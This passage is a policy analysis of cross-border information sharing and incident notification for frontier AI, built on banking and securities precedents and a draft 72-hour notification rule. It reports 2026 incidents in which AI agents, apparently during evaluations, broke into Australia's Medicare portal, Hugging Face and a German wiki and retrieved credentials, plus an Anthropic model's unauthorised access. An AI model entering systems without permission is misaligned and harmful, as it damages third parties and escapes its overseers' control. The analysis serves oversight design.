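**The EU** has the only explicit gateway of the three. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary. They must first have a bilateral or multilateral arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and must respect any relevant trade agreements. The gateway covers only information that the Commission or a member state already holds, such as the documents the Commission has obtained from OpenAI.

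Article 78 also allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. These rules reduce the damage from a leak, but they could leave the Commission with little to share. For example, it might have deleted a useful file before a foreign authority asked for it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators, which carries much less risk for a developer. The criticism is less persuasive when applied to disclosure to foreign regulators, because paragraph 5 sets up a confidential channel for them.

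California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) does not list foreign governments among the recipients of reports. Its sharing provision also does not cover the summaries of risks from internal use, which might interest a foreign authority more than a report on a single incident. Before sending a report to anyone, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

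California could send a report to a federal agency, but the agency would need its own legal permission to pass it abroad. It would be simpler for California to add foreign AI authorities to the list, on the condition that they protect the reports.

**New York's** law is more open. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the state's AI office send reports to "other governmental entities", taking into account an incident's severity and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The Act's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, do not say whether the phrase includes foreign governments. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could try to settle the question by regulation, but a court might still decide that legislators meant only American bodies.

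The reports are exempt from disclosure under New York's freedom-of-information law, but that exemption does not bind a recipient in another country. New York would therefore need a memorandum even if the broad reading is correct. The reports may also be brief, since they need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use.

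#### Does New York's AI office inherit any agreements?

The office is part of the DFS, which has long shared information abroad. Besides its agreements with the ECB and the EBA, the DFS signed the insurance supervisors' memorandum in 2016. It also has an agreement with Israel's central bank, reported in Retail Banker International's *Bank of Israel, NYDFS sign information sharing pact*. One of its predecessors, the state's Banking Department, signed an agreement with Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA (2010).

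None of these agreements appears to cover AI developers. The ECB's memorandum is based on New York's Banking Law and concerns the supervision of banks, while the EBA's is limited to financial matters. The EBA assessed the secrecy rules that the DFS applies to its financial work, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and has its own secrecy provisions. The agreements might help if a bank's use of an AI model threatened the bank's safety, but the AI office would need new ones to share reports about the model's developer.

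It would still benefit from being in the DFS, whose lawyers know how to negotiate these agreements. But most of their foreign contacts work for central banks and financial regulators, not AI authorities.

### How AI secrets differ from bank secrets

A leaked bank file can ruin a customer's reputation or start a run on the bank, but much of the information goes out of date, and a court can order compensation for some of the losses. The most sensitive AI secrets are different because whoever obtains them can use them to cause harm.

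Model weights are the extreme case of confidential information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole that drive and had enough computers could run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards with further training.

The results of tests for dangerous abilities vary more in how much harm their disclosure could do. A score showing that a model can attack company networks would be little help to a criminal, but the full test transcript might contain a working attack. A description of an unpatched flaw becomes less dangerous once the flaw is fixed, so an authority could share it more widely then.

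Trade secrets create a conflict of interest for governments. Many countries want successful AI developers of their own, and an official who has read how a foreign rival trains its models cannot forget it. If a domestic company later adopted the same method, it would be very hard to prove that the idea had come from the regulator, so the MMoU's limits on use would be difficult to enforce.

The risk of a leak also grows with each recipient. Suppose every authority that holds a file has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If nine authorities hold it, as in the hypothetical college for Anthropic, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. If all 131 signatories of the MMoU held it, the chance would be about 73 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the members of an AI agreement shouldn't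 all receive every document.

### Classified information and export controls

Even with a well-drafted memorandum, an American home authority could still need permission from other parts of the government to share information. The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's own test report would not normally be classified, but the government's evaluation of the same model might be. Sharing classified information with a foreign government generally requires approval under national disclosure rules and an agreement on how the recipient will protect it. Especially strict rules cover information about nuclear weapon design, and they could apply to a test of whether a model can explain how to build one.

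The home authority could avoid some of these delays by writing an unclassified version of each finding from the start. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed a similar separation for the American standards body.

Export controls cover certain technical data and technology as well as goods, even when the information is not classified. If a Japanese official in San Francisco reads controlled technical information on a screen, American law can treat this as an export to Japan, although nothing has left the country. A secure reading room therefore does not remove the need for a licence. Most published information is exempt, and sharing many ordinary test results with an allied country would probably not require a licence.

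The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how quickly this can change. While it was in force, even British or Japanese government testers might have needed a licence to use the models. The Commerce Department could prevent this by giving named officials at partner authorities a standing authorisation for agreed types of tests and documents. American export rules already exempt some exports to cooperating governments, but nobody has designed an exemption for AI supervision.

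### A graded scheme for sharing

Because the risks differ so much, an AI agreement could set several grades of access. This scheme is an inference, and no country has adopted it. It extends the practice of bank colleges, whose core members see more detail than the rest. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is another precedent. When police, immigration or asylum authorities provide certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

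The table uses the example of a host authority that wants to know whether a developer can stop an agent from leaving its test environment.

| Grade | What the host authority gets | What it can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusions only | A finding that the controls are adequate or not, with recommended precautions | Whether later events contradict the finding | The evidence and the reasoning |
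| 2. Summaries | The number of tests, their conditions, the failures and the main weaknesses | Whether the conclusion follows from the reported results | That the summary is accurate |
| 3. Documents in a secure room | Transcripts, logs and internal memos, which officials read at the home authority's offices without making copies | Whether the summary matches the records | That the records are genuine and complete |
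| 4. Supervised access to the model | A chance to run its own tests on computers that the home authority controls | Whether the model behaves as the records suggest | That this is the model the developer actually uses |
| Never shared | The weights | – | – |

The visiting officials should choose which records to read in the secure room, as the PCAOB insisted on doing in China. They would not need to read everything. If 5 per cent of the transcripts contradicted the summary, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time. The visitors should include technical staff, because a lawyer may not notice that a test was too easy.

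Supervised access would let the host authority try attacks that nobody else had thought of. To confirm that the host was testing the right model, the home authority could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use at the developer. The host authority would still depend on the home authority to do the comparison honestly, although the host's engineers could watch.

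A host authority that never receives a model's weights can't study the model's internal workings independently. It could send its analysis software to the home authority, which would run it and return the results after checking that they didn't reveal the weights. The ban on sharing weights would not apply to open-weight models.

An authority's normal grade of access should depend on its secrecy laws, its computer security and how much its country relies on the model. The grade could also change with the subject. Brazil might usually receive summaries about a developer, but read the full logs in a secure room after an AI agent broke into a Brazilian hospital's computer systems.

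#### Trusting the home authority

One objection to sharing only conclusions is that the receiving country has to trust the home authority, and it has reasons not to. The Bank of England withheld information about BCCI's loans when the Federal Reserve asked for it, and a government might be even more protective of a leading AI developer.

The home authority's conclusions would be more credible if another country had checked the evidence. Each year, the host authorities could choose one of themselves to examine a sample of the home authority's files in the secure room and tell the others whether the conclusions were justified, without revealing the details. A Japanese official who received only a conclusion would then be relying on, say, Korean inspectors as well as American ones. The home authority should not choose the inspectors, and they should come from countries with different interests.

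The home authority could also give every member a digital fingerprint of the complete file when it issued a conclusion. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents. If an accident later cast doubt on the conclusion, inspectors could compare the file with the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it. They could not detect evidence that the home authority had left out of the file from the start. Countries could catch some of these omissions by testing the released model themselves.

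None of this would help if the home authority refused to let anyone inspect its files. A host authority should then give the home authority's conclusions little more weight than the developer's own claims, and restrict the model locally if the remaining risk is too high.

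## Warning other countries about incidents

A host authority must know that an incident has happened before it can request logs, read them in a secure room or raise them at a college. If an AI agent breaks into a Brazilian hospital's computer systems and nobody in Brazil notices, somebody abroad has to tell the Brazilian authorities. Finance has two arrangements for passing on such news. Securities regulators promise to volunteer useful information, and the authorities that oversee the largest banks plan for each bank's failure in advance.

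Nobody has set up either arrangement for frontier AI. In September 2026 the Australian government learned from a developer's email that an AI agent had breached one of its websites in June.

### Volunteering information

Suppose Singapore's regulator is inspecting a local broker and notices that one client bought shares in a French company days before a takeover. The French regulator can't ask about this client, because it has never heard of him. Under paragraph 13 of IOSCO's MMoU, Singapore's regulator should make "all reasonable efforts" to pass on the information without waiting for a request.

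The promise is weak because Singapore decides whether the information is likely to help the French, and the paragraph sets no deadline. If Singapore doesn't share it, the French will probably never find out and so can't complain. The paragraph also covers only information that would help another regulator enforce its laws, which excludes dangers that break no law.

The rules on using a tip are incomplete too. The MMoU requires both sides to keep unsolicited assistance confidential, but its list of permitted uses covers only information sent in response to a request. A French investigator who receives a tip from Singapore would therefore be wise to ask Singapore before showing it to a prosecutor. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance how recipients may use a warning, because a cybersecurity agency that receives one may have to alert a hospital within the hour.

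### Planning for the failure of one bank

#### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with a large business in London, filed for bankruptcy in New York early on Monday 15 September 2008. British officials already knew it was in trouble, since Barclays had spent the weekend trying to buy it. The deal needed a guarantee, but Britain's FSA would not waive a rule that required Barclays' shareholders to approve it. The British government did not want its taxpayers exposed to an American bank's losses, and the American government would not provide public money either.

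Lehman's London company depended on cash that New York collected every evening and sent back the next day. Its directors learned only on Sunday night that no money would come on Monday. They put the company into administration, a British insolvency procedure, before the markets opened. The administrators said about $8 billion had left for New York just before the weekend.

German and Japanese regulators then restricted Lehman's local companies to protect creditors in their own countries. More than 75 separate insolvency proceedings followed worldwide. The home and host authorities had no shared plan, so each improvised with the powers it had.

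#### Crisis management groups

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) made joint planning for bank failures an international standard in 2011. A crisis management group brings together the home authority and the most important host authorities of one very large bank, including central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities (the bodies that take over a failing bank). The group plans what to do if the bank fails, whereas a supervisory college mostly discusses a bank that is still healthy.

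For most of these banks the preferred plan is a bail-in. The home authority cancels the bank's shares and turns some of its bonds into new shares, so that investors bear the losses and the bank can stay in business. The group regularly reviews what might prevent this, such as a foreign court refusing to recognise the conversion. Its members also sign a cooperation agreement, under which the home authority should alert the others promptly if the bank gets into serious difficulty.

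The FSB's standards don't require any country to sacrifice its own stability. A host authority may act alone if cooperation fails, although it is supposed to consider the effects in other countries. Separate FSB guidance from 2015 covers how to keep countries informed if the bank is important there but they have no seat in the group.

#### Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse had a crisis management group and a detailed plan. Customers began withdrawing large sums in October 2022, and over the following months the Swiss regulator worked closely with a core group of American and British authorities. Those foreign authorities therefore had far more warning than the British had about Lehman.

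On Sunday 19 March 2023 the Swiss government departed from the plan and announced that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs, with public guarantees and without the usual shareholder votes. Switzerland also wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, even though Credit Suisse's shareholders still received something. The next day, EU authorities and the Bank of England publicly assured investors that under their own rules shareholders would lose money before holders of such bonds.

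Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said soon afterwards that following the original plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis. She may be right, but nobody can test her claim, and Switzerland had strong reasons of its own to prefer a rescue by another Swiss bank.

The FSB's review that October, *2023 Bank Failures*, found that the bail-in had been a workable alternative and that the years of preparation had been useful. It reported good cooperation within the core group but called for better communication with host authorities outside it, and for more work on the legal obstacles to cross-border bail-ins, especially under US securities law. The review is fairly good evidence that a standing group improves warnings, although the FSB was assessing a system it had designed. It gives host authorities no reason to assume that a home government will follow the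 agreed plan.

An AI version of a bank's crisis management group could plan for the theft of a developer's model weights, or for an AI agent that the developer can't stop. Its members would agree on who could order a shutdown, which hospitals and banks would need notice first, and whom to call at night. This is an inference from banking, and judging by Credit Suisse, the contacts and rehearsals would probably be more dependable than the plan itself.

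### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

#### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. The portal publishes statistics on the country's public health insurance and is run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

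OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. It used an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read the message until the following afternoon. After the weekend, staff began checking whether the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

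Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, about the breach on 15 September. It first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

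Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

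Waiting for a complete investigation did not make the first notice accurate. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the company's fuller statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Both accounts say that OpenAI found no sign of access to patients' records.

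#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes its dates from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. OpenAI found related activity on its own systems on 19 July. It learned that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

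OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026) and published a 38-page technical report on 26 August (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Willison's timeline lists no notice to any government. The FBI would not comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

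An authority that received both companies' reports might have connected them a few days earlier. That would have helped only a little here, because Hugging Face had itself detected and disclosed the attack. Services Australia, by contrast, had not noticed anything.

#### A German website

In May, before either of those break-ins, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 7 September the European Commission said it had received an incident report from the company (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

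| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | German website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | July | May |
| OpenAI identified it | By 12 August | 19–20 July | Weeks before September, according to employees |
| First known notice to a government | Australia, 10 September | None in OpenAI's timeline | European Commission, by 7 September |
| First public disclosure | 24 September, by the prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Early September, by Reuters |

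### Reporting deadlines stop at the border

Three sets of AI rules now give developers a deadline for reporting serious incidents. The last column shows when a report on the Medicare breach would have been due if the rules had applied and the deadline had run from 12 August.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's AI office | 15 August |
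| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice suggests five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | About 17 August |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | 27 August |

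Even under California's deadline, a report would have been due two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But it would have gone to the state government, which would have had no duty to forward it abroad, or even clear permission. New York and the EU have more freedom to share reports, but neither has to. California's 24-hour rule is a possible exception, since an "appropriate" authority could conceivably be a foreign one, though legislators probably meant local police.

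The Medicare breach might not have triggered these rules. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and New York's is similar. An agent that quietly copies files from a health agency's server would probably not meet either definition. Data-breach laws don't fill the gap, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

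The EU's reporting threshold is less clear. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

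The EU can at least question developers after an incident becomes public. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Australia has no law that gives it a comparable power, although its government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

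### Warnings about a model that has not yet caused harm

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking, and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Other governments wanted to know how much danger their banks and hospitals were in, but no agreement entitled them to a briefing or a test.

Access depended largely on existing relationships. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that April. The same month, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a bulletin on what frontier AI meant for banks' security, which it updated in July. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that the bulletin names Mythos Preview and warns that it can find and exploit weaknesses "at machine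 speed". This shows that the Canadian supervisor took the model seriously, but not that the supervisor had tested it or received a private warning.

Foreign testers could also lose access to Mythos just as their own countries' banks were asking what it could do. Wealth Professional, citing Reuters, reports that the American government at one point restricted the model to US nationals.

In June, G7 leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate on frontier AI, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. He said that many jurisdictions lacked procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, and that cyberattacks were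 the most immediate concern for finance.

Bailey asked governments to support safe and responsible release "as a priority", and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. FSB (2026) adds that the board was considering what it could do within its own mandate. Its summary of the letter includes no deadline for telling another country about a dangerous model and does not identify who would have to do so. Finance ministries and central banks have little direct power over AI developers, so they would need other parts of their governments to act.

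### A draft notification rule

The following rule is an inference from the financial record and the incidents of 2026, and no country has adopted it. It covers only incidents. A warning about a new model's abilities would need a separate procedure, probably through a supervisory college.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its model entered or changed another organisation's system in a foreign country without permission, whether or not it did any damage |
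| Clock | 72 hours from the first internal record of the incident, with a fuller report 14 days after the notice |
| Minimum content | The time, the system affected, what the model read or changed, whether the weakness is still open, which logs the developer has kept, and a person to call |
| Recipient | A contact point in the affected country that is staffed day and night, with copies to the affected organisation and the home authority |

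The duty to notify applies whether or not there was harm, because the developer can rarely judge how much harm it has done on somebody else's server. The first notice may say "not yet known" under any heading, and the developer must correct errors as it finds them. If the contact point does not confirm receipt within a day, the developer must telephone.

In banking, the home authority would pass on the warning. Here the notice would go directly to the affected country, because the United States has no such authority for AI and a home government might want to protect a leading company. Under the draft rule, the home authority could ask the host to keep a notice secret but could not stop it from being sent. An affected country would also have to promise not to publish an unfixed weakness or use it against others. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with Australia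 on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia could therefore propose terms like these and later put them into its planned law.

#### The rule applied to the Medicare breach

| Date | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing, since OpenAI had not noticed |
| 12 August | OpenAI had documented the breach by this date | The clock starts |
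| 15 August | – | OpenAI notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and any home authority |
| 16 August | – | The Directorate confirms receipt, or OpenAI telephones |
| 29 August | – | OpenAI sends a fuller report |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox | – |
| 15 September | Services Australia told the Directorate | – |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | – |

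OpenAI would have notified Services Australia 26 days earlier, and the national cybersecurity agency would have known 31 days earlier. The deadline would have fallen on a Saturday, so the contact point needs staff at weekends. The September email went to an ordinary office and was delayed by a weekend.

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies, and these cases are harder to judge. At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved statistics that may or may not have been meant for the public. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public tool returned some internal technical information. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and they seem to have downloaded only public material.

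The draft rule would probably cover the Victorian case and perhaps the one in New South Wales, but not the failed attempts. If developers had to report every failed attempt within 72 hours, an agency might receive thousands of notices and overlook an important one. A monthly summary would be enough for most failed attempts and would still let an agency notice if several developers' agents were trying the same systems.

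The rule would not have shortened the longest delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach. OpenAI reviewed its old runs only because of the incident at Hugging Face. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, like the developer in the São Paulo example, it might have found nothing.

If the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, a company can benefit from not looking. The rule would therefore also need to require developers to check, within perhaps a week, the logs of any test in which an agent could reach the internet. Had OpenAI found the breach within a week, the same 72-hour deadline would have required it to notify Canberra by 29 June.

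## Judging whether cooperation works or a stronger authority is needed

Securities regulators now exchange information more than 6,000 times a year under the MMoU, but that number doesn't measure whether the exchanges catch wrongdoers or make anyone safer. Economists have tried to test this by comparing countries and banks before and after their supervisors began to cooperate, and they mostly report benefits. However, cooperation did not measurably help the largest banks, and banks moved risk into countries that the agreements did not cover.

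These findings matter for AI because governments may eventually have to choose between cooperation and a common authority with its own power over developers. The EU has already chosen a common authority for its largest banks.

### What joining the MMoU changed

Regulators joined the MMoU in different years, which gives researchers something close to a natural experiment. Singapore's regulator joined in 2005, the Dutch one in 2007 and the Swiss one in 2010. For about three years, Singapore could use the agreement with the Netherlands but not with Switzerland. If its dealings with the Netherlands changed in 2007 and those with Switzerland changed only in 2010, the agreement is a likely cause.

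Roger Silvers, a professor at the University of Utah and a former SEC economist, has used this method several times. Silvers (2018), in *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, found that the SEC became much more likely to act against a foreign company listed in the United States once the company's home regulator had joined. Silvers (2021), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, estimates that the likelihood about tripled, after controlling for other factors.

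The SEC's older bilateral memoranda made no discernible difference to enforcement. Silvers concludes that a network gives regulators stronger reasons to cooperate than a bilateral agreement does. IOSCO's screening may also explain part of the gap between the network's results and those of the bilateral memoranda, since the SEC signed its first bilateral memoranda before it had the power to carry them out.

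The enforcement result is a count of cases, so it does not show how many frauds were prevented. Some of the effect may also come from better domestic regulators rather than from sharing files, because many countries had to strengthen their own laws before they could join.

#### Trading costs and investment

Silvers tried to separate the effect of cooperation from that of legal reform in a study of trading costs. Dealers buy a share for slightly less than they sell it for, and they widen this gap when they fear the other side has inside information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Influence of Cross-Border Cooperation on Equity Market Liquidity* (2018) describes the results, which rest on more than 1.1 million quarterly observations from 59 markets. After a country joined, the gap narrowed by 7 to 13 per cent for shares listed only at home, but that figure includes any benefit from the country's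 legal reforms. For shares also listed abroad, the gap narrowed by a further 18 to 25 per cent once both countries' regulators were members, which is the better measure of cooperation itself.

The gains were larger when the two countries owned more of each other's shares, which Silvers reads as a sign that regulators consider what they will get in return. This is some evidence for the worry that the United States would do little for Brazil under an AI agreement.

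The 2021 paper measures how much investors in one country put into the shares of another. It uses International Monetary Fund data for 2001 to 2017, covering 88 investing countries and 203 receiving ones. In simplified form, the model is:

investment = exp(0.105 × *L* + other factors)

*L* is 1 if both countries' regulators have joined the MMoU and 0 if not. The other factors account for anything fixed about the pair of countries, such as distance, and anything that affects all of a country's investment in a given year, such as a recession. Since exp(0.105) is about 1.11, a link is associated with about 11 per cent more investment. Average cross-border shareholdings over the period were $16.8 trillion, so Silvers values the effect at about $1.8 trillion. A more traditional statistical method gives 20 per cent, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the method.

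The 11 per cent is relative to pairs of countries without a link. If an investor sold shares in an unlinked country to buy shares in a linked one, the move would show up as a gain, even though total investment abroad had not changed.

An earlier study did find investors moving money in this way, though between companies from the same country. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett, Silvers and colleagues, 2020) examined where mutual funds invested after a country joined. Foreign investment in companies that were also listed in the United States rose by $110 billion relative to investment in other companies from the same countries. A 2018 version of the study covered 1,232 funds from 65 countries, according to Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018). American funds shifted their holdings towards the companies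 with US listings by 2 per cent, and other funds by 7 per cent.

Investors from third countries benefited most from the SEC's longer reach, without their own regulators doing anything. Something similar could happen with AI, though this is an inference. If the European Commission used foreign records to make a developer fix a dangerous model, users in Kenya would be safer too. A government that expects to benefit this way might leave the work to others.

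According to Silvers, Lang and colleagues found no net change in investment between countries, but their study was poorly suited to detecting one. The evidence that the MMoU increased enforcement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased overall investment.

### What cooperation did for banks

The best study of agreements between bank supervisors is *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2023). It covers 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013 and uses hand-collected data on agreements ranging from simple memoranda to common supervisors. By 2013, only 12 per cent of the pairs had an agreement.

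They then took 197 international banks and calculated how much of each bank's foreign business was in countries whose supervisor had an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. They compared this share with the bank's Z-score, a measure of how far it is from insolvency:

*Z* = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ volatility of return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1 per cent on its assets, has equity worth 8 per cent of them, and has a return that typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a year. Its Z-score is (1 + 8) ÷ 1.5, or 6. Its return would have to fall by six times its typical variation before losses used up its equity.

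An increase in coverage of one standard deviation (about 45 percentage points) was associated with a 24 per cent higher Z-score. The improvement came from steadier profits, not from more capital. Beck and colleagues suggest that international rules already cover capital well, whereas the riskiness of a bank's loans is hard to see from a distance, so supervisors gain more from talking to each other about loan risk.

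Cooperation had a measurable effect only in the smaller half of the sample, where the Z-score rose by 53 per cent. Even these banks had average assets of $22.2 billion, according to VoxEU. The larger half includes the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Banks with many subsidiaries also showed no benefit, which suggests that complexity is the reason.

Frontier AI developers resemble large banks in how much harm they could do, but they usually have far fewer foreign subsidiaries, and their complexity is in their technology. It is therefore uncertain whether the poor result for large banks would carry over to AI.

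Another finding would probably apply to frontier AI developers too. The benefit of cooperation between supervisors was more than twice as large where the law required a licensed outside auditor to check banks' accounts, and it grew with the strictness of both supervisors. Supervisors seem to gain little from exchanging information that nobody has verified.

The study cannot prove that cooperation caused the improvement. Countries may cooperate more when their banks are already in trouble, or when they are becoming closer in other ways. To allow for this, the researchers predicted which countries would cooperate from how similarly they voted at the United Nations, which a single bank can hardly influence, and the result held. They found no information for 880 pairs of countries and assumed those pairs had no agreement, but they also ran a check that left them out.

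#### Moving risk to countries outside the agreement

Cooperation can also push risk elsewhere. In 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland had subsidiaries in nine countries, and only Mexico's supervisor had a cooperation agreement with Britain. In 2009 Britain signed agreements with Ireland, Poland and Romania. Excluding the Argentine subsidiary, the share of the group's foreign assets in countries covered by an agreement rose from 0.1 to 93 per cent. If cooperation makes it harder to take risks in Poland, the bank has a reason to take them in Argentina.

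Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *Cooperation Externalities*, looked for this pattern in 113 banking groups with 663 foreign subsidiaries. Their strictest test compared two subsidiaries in the same country whose parents also shared a home country. The only relevant difference was where else each group did business, which determined how much a new agreement affected it. A typical increase in the agreements' coverage of the rest of the group raised a subsidiary's lending by 20 per cent. The subsidiary also borrowed more relative to its capital. Among large loans made by several banks together, the shift was strongest for the riskier loans.

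The published version of *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) covers 268 agreements and estimates that this behaviour distorts a country's foreign lending by 21 per cent on average. The effect is larger where supervision is weak. The 2022 version estimated the average at 16 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

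The underlying problem is that agreements often leave out countries where the banks operate. On average, an agreement covered 41 per cent of the countries in which the affected banks had subsidiaries. The researchers considered three remedies: match each agreement to the banks' operations, include as many countries as possible, or consult the supervisors of other affected countries before signing. The shift was smaller when the outside country had its own agreements with the others.

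An AI developer might respond in the same way. It cannot easily move a large data centre, but it can rent computers in another country for a risky test, or hire a company there to run it. An AI agreement would therefore need to cover the developer's work wherever it is done, including by contractors and cloud providers, and not only at its head office. This is an inference from banking, since no AI agreement yet exists for a developer to avoid.

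### Crypto firms as the nearest precedent

Most of these studies describe mature industries with well-established regulators. Crypto, the closer parallel to AI, is newer and less evenly regulated. In October 2025, IOSCO and the FSB each published a crypto review, with IOSCO's covering 20 jurisdictions and the FSB's covering 37, according to their joint note, *Progress towards implementing comprehensive regulatory frameworks for crypto-asset activities* (FSB, 2025).

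The full review, FSB (2025), calls cross-border cooperation "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient". Regulators used the MMoU and similar agreements mainly for investigations and sometimes for licensing, but rarely for supervision or spotting dangers to the financial system. IOSCO's results were similar, with one or two requests a year.

The agreements themselves were plentiful. In IOSCO's review, 13 of the 20 jurisdictions had signed the EMMoU as well as the MMoU, and 19 had some further regional or bilateral arrangement. The reviewers gave several reasons why so little information moved:

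- **New rules.** Only 11 of the jurisdictions that the FSB reviewed, counting the EU as one, had finished their rules for crypto firms. Five had finished rules for global stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a steady value.
- **Split responsibilities.** A central bank may oversee stablecoins, while the securities regulator is the one that signed the MMoU. Foreign regulators often could not tell whom to ask.
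- **Different definitions.** One country treats a token as a security and another treats it as a means of payment, so an agreement about securities may not apply.
- **Secrecy and trust.** Privacy laws stopped some exchanges, and some authorities feared leaks or doubted that they would get help in return.

All of these problems already exist in AI. Australia's Medicare breach involved a health agency, a cybersecurity agency and an AI safety institute, and countries define "AI incident" differently. But the reviews were done early, and regulators may use the agreements more once their rules are in force. Many regulators in IOSCO's review also wanted supervisory colleges for the largest crypto firms.

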